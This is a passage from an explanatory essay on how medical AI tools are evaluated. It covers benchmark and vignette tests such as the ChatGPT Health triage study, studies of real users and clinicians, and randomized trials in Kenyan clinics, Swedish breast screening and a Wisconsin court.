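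All of these results are waiting times, a process measure, and they depend on the models' assumptions. The modellers assume that scans arrive at a steady average rate, although real departments have rushes. They also assume that radiologists obey every flag, that the software doesn't change how long a scan takes to read, and that the tools make mistakes independently of one another. The researchers tested the assumption that radiologists interrupt their current scan to read a flagged one, and found that both savings and delays shrink if radiologists finish the current scan first. They report that real hospital data support the earlier model, which has one tool and one disease. The version with several diseases hasn't been confirmed this way, because that would require data on every condition on a reading list and the times when each scan joined the list, a radiologist opened it and the report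 was finished.

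## Tests on set cases, with and without human users

The queueing models took a tool's error rates as given. Researchers get those rates by running the software on set cases and comparing its output with an answer key. The cases are either old patient records or short written descriptions called vignettes. In some studies the software works alone. In others a patient or clinician uses it, and the researchers score that person's answer. Neither kind of test changes anyone's care, so neither measures net effect, but the gap between the two scores gives a first idea of how much accuracy is lost before anyone makes a decision.

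### Triage software tested alone

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 comparative studies from 2010 to 2025. They pooled AUCs from only four of these, all predicting critical care or deterioration among adults in emergency departments, and the pooled AUC was 0.874. The studies varied a good deal, and a similar new study could plausibly report an AUC anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that directly compared AI-assisted models with a conventional method, the AI-assisted models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

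The reviewers then modelled what such tools might do in a department. Under their assumptions about thresholds and how common critical illness is, the software would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, the software would raise three or four more false alarms for each extra critically ill patient it catches. That would be worthwhile if catching one such patient matters as much as avoiding nine false alarms. The nurses in the Californian study missed about 100 critically ill patients per 10,000 visits.

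These gains are projections from error rates, though, and no department has observed them. Many of the underlying studies reported calibration poorly or never tested the model at another hospital. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a good AUC does not establish that a tool beats conventional triage at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that patients do better with it.

### Choosing the correct answer

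An accuracy score also depends on what the researchers count as correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program widely used by American health systems to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The program ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Closing that gap would have raised the Black share of the group from 18% to 47%.

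The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's scores with the patients' actual illnesses. More tests against cost records would not have exposed it, because the program's predictions matched those records.

Expert opinion is the usual alternative, but experts can be wrong. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' ratings as the standard for about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians in 76.1% of cases, nurses in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. The nurses' low figure measures agreement with physicians, so the study counted every disagreement as the nurse's error, even if the nurse was right about the child. Sax and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their answer key on treatments and deaths, but their key would not count a survivor as critically ill if no doctor recognized or treated the illness.

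### Failure at new sites

A model can also do well on its developer's data and badly elsewhere, because hospitals differ in their patients, how staff record vital signs and when doctors order tests. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis alert. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same alert across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

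Some of the shortfall may come from sepsis that doctors prevented, as van Amsterdam and colleagues warn. Even so, when only one flagged patient in eight develops sepsis, the false alarms are a heavy burden. A hospital can run this kind of check on its own records before it buys the software. Before-and-after studies address the separate question of what happens to patients when hospitals switch such alerts on.

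### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 vignettes for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each vignette in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses, changing the patient's race and sex, adding or removing a relative's remark that played down the symptoms, and adding or removing an obstacle to getting care. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

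Three physicians set the correct answers, using published guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. For the other half only one level was correct, and the results were these:

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
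| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The last row drew the attention because it means that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). But those responses came from only four vignettes, which described either an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the software undertriaged none of them in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give an undertriage rate of 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service fails people with real emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to write up.

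The journal's reviewers raised several of these points before publication. According to the *Peer Review File*, one of them worried that the main claim rested on four vignettes, doubted that real people write such prompts, and suggested letting the software answer freely. The same reviewer noted that the variants mostly left the answer unchanged, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. The researchers replied that standard prompts let them isolate the effect of each change, and that real users, who describe their symptoms less completely, would probably get worse advice.

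Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They ran the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variants, through six newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a physician-checked, patient-style rewrite with the same facts. They asked the models for either a letter choice or an ordinary written answer, and two AI models converted the written answers into letters.

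| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Between the first row and the last, overall accuracy hardly changed, but undertriage of the emergencies tripled. All the written "misses" in the last row amounted to advice to be seen the same day, often with an instruction to go straight to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the patient could not take one. The four-letter scale has no letter for such an answer, so the AI judges scored it as C. Across all the written answers in patient-style wording, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. That is reasonable in a conversation, but a single-turn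 test scores the answer as if the conversation were over.

Models can also do better in written answers than in multiple choice. In a smaller experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers but in none of 25 multiple-choice answers. GPT-5.2 did so in 25 written answers and 4 multiple-choice answers, and two Claude models did so every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper had concluded from experiments like this one that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but the researchers withdrew that general claim when results from the full set of vignettes suggested the opposite.

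They also disputed the answer key. A physician who had not seen the AI judges' scores reviewed 15 contested responses and chose a level within the original study's accepted range for only six. That physician did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues had described the missed cases as "presentations that no experienced clinician would delay." If physicians disagree about the asthma case, most of the 51.6% depends on a contested answer.

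The five ketoacidosis misses are harder to dismiss, because the six newer models sent that patient to the emergency department every time, in every format. The comparison is inexact, since all five misses came from the version with laboratory results, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the plain variant, which ChatGPT Health had also answered correctly. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Their design also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because each format produced a fresh answer.

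### Newer models and finer measures

Scores on other case sets vary just as widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and found no overall improvement in the newer models.

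Newer models still differ from one another on dangerous cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The samples are so small that the difference between the first two models is only four responses.

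Models with similar accuracy can also behave very differently when a case is unclear. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort reports of patient-safety incidents under a written policy. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal accuracy, but GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 on passing ambiguous reports to a human, while GPT-5 scored 7.8. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would not see that GPT-5 is much worse at referring doubtful cases to staff.

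### Members of the public using chatbots

A vignette already contains the relevant facts in a sensible order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an outpatient study the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

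In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people assess medical scenarios with and without help from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person might reasonably suspect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

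| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the best course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

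On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and picked the best course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and about 43% of all answers to that question were right. Users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

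The table shows that the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when people described the scenario in their own words than when the models received the full text. It also shows that about half of the models' correct suggestions were missing from users' final answers.

To see why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Users also had trouble choosing among suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed,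 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who studies diagnosis, read this study alongside the ChatGPT Health test and concluded in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that language models do well with a classic case presentation but may be unsafe with unstructured or incomplete information. The later experiment on format suggests that missing information matters more than lack of structure. Rewriting a vignette in a patient's words while keeping every fact lowered the newer models' accuracy by about three points at most, and not at all if they answered with a letter. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a hint that software should ask better questions.

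### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

Developers commonly test medical models on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, whereas users struggled to provide the facts and to choose from the possible answers.

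The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real users. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, the ten simulated users either all got the course of action right or all got it wrong. When simulated users did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only two or three points better at choosing a course of action and no better at naming the condition.

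Automatic scoring has similar trouble replacing human judgment. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes judging patient triage tools on qualities such as clarity, jargon and whether they ask enough questions. It compares people's ratings with GPT-5.2's on a scale from 1 to 6. Clinicians gave one set of outputs an average of 5.75 and the model gave it 4.54, but their averages for another set were much closer, at 4.63 and 4.24. Scores from a standard readability formula were almost unrelated to how clear non-clinicians found the text.

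Bean's participants used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The researchers leave open whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how well the software performs alone and how well people perform with it. A larger trial may help answer this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* assigned 6,360 people to DeepSeek or a search engine. Its registry entry lists it as completed, but no results have appeared.

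The participants were also not ill but were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were, and a person with real chest pain might write more or less carefully. For judging net effect, the finding of no difference in the course of action matters more than the worse result on naming conditions, because someone who cannot name meningitis but calls an ambulance has done the important thing.

### Clinicians using AI

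Early trials gave mixed results on whether the software helps doctors, who might be expected to get more out of it because they know which facts matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did better than either group. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient, such as which tests and treatments to order. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

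*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists read chest X-rays no better on average with AI predictions than without them, although the AI alone did better than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that a clinic would usually do best to give a case to either the radiologist or the software, not both.

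Doctors can also trust software too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 paired decisions on skin conditions from 46 physicians. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that the model's answers or citations would be wrong on some questions. The physicians' accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. The average gain in such a study depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include, so the gain could be smaller, or become a loss, in a clinic where the model is wrong more often.

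Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments of this kind from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone outperformed the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

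When a person can overrule software, the two together can be less accurate than the software alone. Suppose software rates 90 of 100 patients correctly and a nurse changes 12 of its ratings. Even if the nurse corrects five of the ten errors, the other seven changes make correct ratings wrong, so the pair rates only 88 patients correctly.

However, the comparison with "the better of the two" can mislead a hospital, because without the tool the nurse works alone. If the nurse alone would have rated 80 patients correctly, a score of 88 with the tool is a gain in accuracy, even though the software alone would have scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it.

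This choice of comparison matters more with recent systems because they are so far ahead of physicians on set cases. Microsoft AI (October 2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, describes a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. This removes part of the preformulation problem, because the software has to find the facts itself. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, a physician who used the system would do better than one without it and worse than the system alone. The simulated patient also answers every question accurately, unlike Bean's participants. Trials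 in working services, such as one in Kenyan clinics, are needed to measure how much patients gain when their doctors use such systems.

### When the worry is harm

The gap between what software can do and what people achieve with it also matters for misuse. AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

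A regulator relying on the written scores would have overestimated the danger from those models, much as a health service relying on exam scores would have overestimated the benefit of a chatbot. But a study can find "no significant difference" even when there is a small effect, and the models have improved since.

### How often evaluations go further

Studies with human users are still uncommon, and studies of effects are rarer. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 of them reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on data collected earlier. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues,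 2025) reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care and found that only 5% used data from the care of real patients.

Outside medicine, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social purposes such as disaster response, education and public administration. An agent here is software that plans, coordinates or acts toward a goal. Only 28 of the papers (25%) reported any real-world use or even a small test, and the rest described an idea or a simulation. Most (73%) did not name a place where the system would work. Papers about institutions and social policy named one least often, although local law and politics matter most in those areas.

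These counts are approximate. Nemkova and colleagues relied on titles and abstracts and used language models for much of the coding. The models' coding of whether a system had reached real use matched a human coder's for 70% of a sample weighted toward difficult papers. Some abstracts probably leave out a field test that the full paper describes. But the 25% includes small studies with recruited volunteers, so the share of papers that studied a system in ordinary use must be lower.

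### What tests on set cases do well

Tests on set cases are good at ruling systems out. If software gives bad advice when it has every relevant fact, it will probably not do better with half of them. Such tests can also correct a buyer's assumptions at little cost. Three models trained specially for medicine came near the bottom in *PSEBench*, with accuracy between 45.5% and 61.1%, although a hospital might expect such models to be the safer choice for sorting safety reports. A bad score needs checking when the answer format could have caused it, as when Gemini's written answer sent the asthma patient to hospital but the letter it chose did not.

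Tests on set cases can also locate a fault, because the tester can change one detail and keep everything else the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a patient with suicidal thoughts. It displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. In further scenarios, too, whether the banner appeared did not depend on how serious the case was. This fault would be hard to find in a study of real users, since few conversations would differ only in laboratory results, and people would be at risk while the researchers collected those conversations.

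Once testers know where a fault lies, they can try a repair on the same cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon a doctor must see the patient. In a single run, it then got 90.0% of the vignettes right, compared with 74.2% for its written answers without the instruction. They think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. Such a test would be as repeatable as a vignette, and the model could ask for the glucose reading before deciding where to send the patient.

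## Randomized trials in working services

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who uses the software while the institution goes on with its normal work. Without randomization, the most careful clinicians in a hospital might be the first to try a new tool, and their patients would do better than other patients even if the tool were useless. Few such trials exist for software that advises clinicians or judges. In two of the most informative, one in Kenyan clinics and one in an American court, the software changed people's decisions, but researchers could not detect a change in outcomes for the patients or defendants.

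### What random assignment does

Let Z be 1 for patients whose clinician has the tool and 0 for the others. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes has two parts:

mean(Y | Z = 1) − mean(Y | Z = 0) = mean(Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1) + [mean(Y(0) | Z = 1) − mean(Y(0) | Z = 0)]

The first part is the tool's effect on the patients whose clinicians had it. The part in square brackets is the difference that would have existed without any software. If treatment fails for 2% of careful clinicians' patients and 3% of everyone else's, and only the careful clinicians adopt a useless tool, a simple comparison makes the tool appear to reduce failures by one percentage point. Random assignment makes the bracketed part zero on average, even for differences that nobody recorded. The groups in any one trial still differ by luck, and the confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the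 result.

The equation assumes that a patient's outcome doesn't depend on whether other patients' clinicians have the tool. A spillover, which is an effect on people the system wasn't applied to, breaks that assumption. If a tool adds three minutes to each consultation that uses it and all patients share a waiting room, patients in both groups wait longer, so comparing the groups would show no increase in waiting time.

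### Whom to randomize

The simplest design assigns individual cases to be handled with or without the tool. For example, a clerk can print a risk score for every second defendant. But a clinician who sees the tool's advice about some patients may learn from it and treat the others differently. This contamination usually makes a tool look less useful than it is, because the two groups become more alike. Researchers can reduce it by assigning clinicians instead of patients, although colleagues still talk to each other. Assigning whole hospitals prevents most contamination and also captures effects on a shared queue, but it requires many hospitals.

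A trial that assigns groups, such as clinicians or hospitals, is a cluster-randomized trial. It needs more patients because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The required number grows by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician. With 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 randomized individually.

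Trials of software that advises people can also mislead because people may respond differently depending on how many cases come with advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models this problem formally. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in only some cases may ignore it in all of them. In one version of the model, the judge starts following the score only once the share of cases that come with one passes a threshold. If that threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will find no effect, although a full rollout would have one. A trial can also overestimate the effect, because a clinician with time to act on five alerts a day may follow them all in a small trial but ignore many after a full rollout.

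Economists deal with similar problems by randomizing twice. They would first randomly assign each judge a share of cases, such as 25%, 50% or 100%, and then choose the cases at random. In simulations using data from a real court trial, Raji and Liu showed that such design choices can change the estimated effect, but they did not show that real judges behave as they did in the simulation.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

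Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification and are not physicians, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a part of it. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

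*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits. The last two columns below are calculated from the published reductions.

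| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% | 49% |

These are process measures, which the physicians took from the notes without seeing a patient. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the care was the same, which may partly explain why history-taking improved most. The physicians also agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

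The size of the effect depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda ran the tool silently for the clinicians without access, so it could see which alerts they would have received. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the software and the coaching campaign.

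Clinicians also learned from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. If Penda had switched the tool on and off from patient to patient, clinicians would have applied what they learned to patients in the comparison group.

In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

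### The trial of treatment failure

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used a patient outcome, treatment failure, as its main measure. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged each reported event.

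As in the earlier study, the notes improved. With the tool, the odds that a reviewer found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

These figures seem to contradict each other. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, while the adjusted ratio favours it. The researchers do not explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for whatever reason, the raw comparison partly compares clinics.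 An invented example with 1,000 patients in each group shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 18 failures in 600 patients (3.0%) | 12 in 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 7 in 700 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 21 in 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 in 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because more of its patients came from clinic A, where failures are more common. The trial's statistical model compares patients within clinics and allows for differences between clinicians, so its estimate is more reliable than the raw one. The estimate is still fragile because it rests on 196 failures, about two per clinician. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent results because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward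 the average. Assigning clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in the first study, would have reduced the imbalance.

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. If those rates held for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 prevented to 400 caused. The tool is unlikely to halve the failure rate, but a worthwhile benefit is quite possible, particularly as the model costs only about four US cents per patient.

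The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its planners chose the sample size to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. With the same allowance for clustering, a trial would need roughly 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Deaths and hospital admissions affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and an outside analysis found that a trial of these outcomes might need more than 100,000 patients.

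### What clinicians did with the red alerts

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or wholly unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost after the software gave its advice. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives for following the alerts, because the researchers wanted to study routine use. Some refusals may have been more justified than they appeared to a panel working from records. In the earlier study, one clinician complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

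### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. The first Penda study suggests that the link between treatment errors and patient outcomes can be weak. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes very little when so many illnesses resolve by themselves.

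Fourteen days of follow-up is also too short to capture benefits such as the strokes prevented years later by treating high blood pressure. Improvement was hard to show at Penda because an earlier system of computerized reminders, along with other quality work, had already raised its adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. There was also some contamination between the groups, because their clinicians shared buildings and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool.

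Another possibility is that decisions improved less than the notes did. AI Consult let clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into the record, so reviewers may have been rating the model's text as well as the clinician's judgment. Measures that depended less on wording showed no clear improvement. Correct use of antibiotics, incorrect use of antimalarials, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure were similar in the two groups.

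Outcome measures can mislead too. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently went elsewhere because they wanted a prescription. If a trial counted visits to other clinics as failures, a tool could score worse for reducing unnecessary prescriptions.

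A process measure is most useful when earlier trials have shown that the process helps patients. If a drug is known to prevent deaths after a heart attack, a trial that counts how many eligible patients receive the drug needs far fewer patients than a trial that counts deaths. Nobody has established such a link between the quality of a clinical note and patient outcomes.

Most trials of medical AI measure something close to the software's own task. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials and found that 81% reported a positive result on their main measure. That measure was usually diagnostic yield or performance, and most of the trials took place at a single centre, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of how often such software improves health. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 survey of 41 trials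 of machine learning in health care, which found that failure to follow reporting standards was widespread.

### A success in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial shows what a trial can achieve with a narrow task and a large sample. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to one of two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones.

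Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the comparison group. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also covered the next two years. Doctors diagnosed interval cancers, which are found between screenings, in 82 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the comparison group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set beforehand for accepting the new method.

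The MASAI trial succeeded partly because it tested whether screening with less labour was at least about as safe, whereas the Kenyan researchers had to show that care had improved. MASAI's software also fed directly into the decision to call a woman back for more tests, so no separate adviser had to be persuaded.

How much the extra detections improve health is less certain. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women, but others may never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate is closer to what patients care about than the detection rate, but the trial has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

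### A risk score for judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court and of committing a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges mainly choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return.

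In the county's trial, clerks calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, calls this the first randomized field trial of how such a score affects judges' decisions. Other studies had used laboratory experiments or compared courts before and after they adopted a score.

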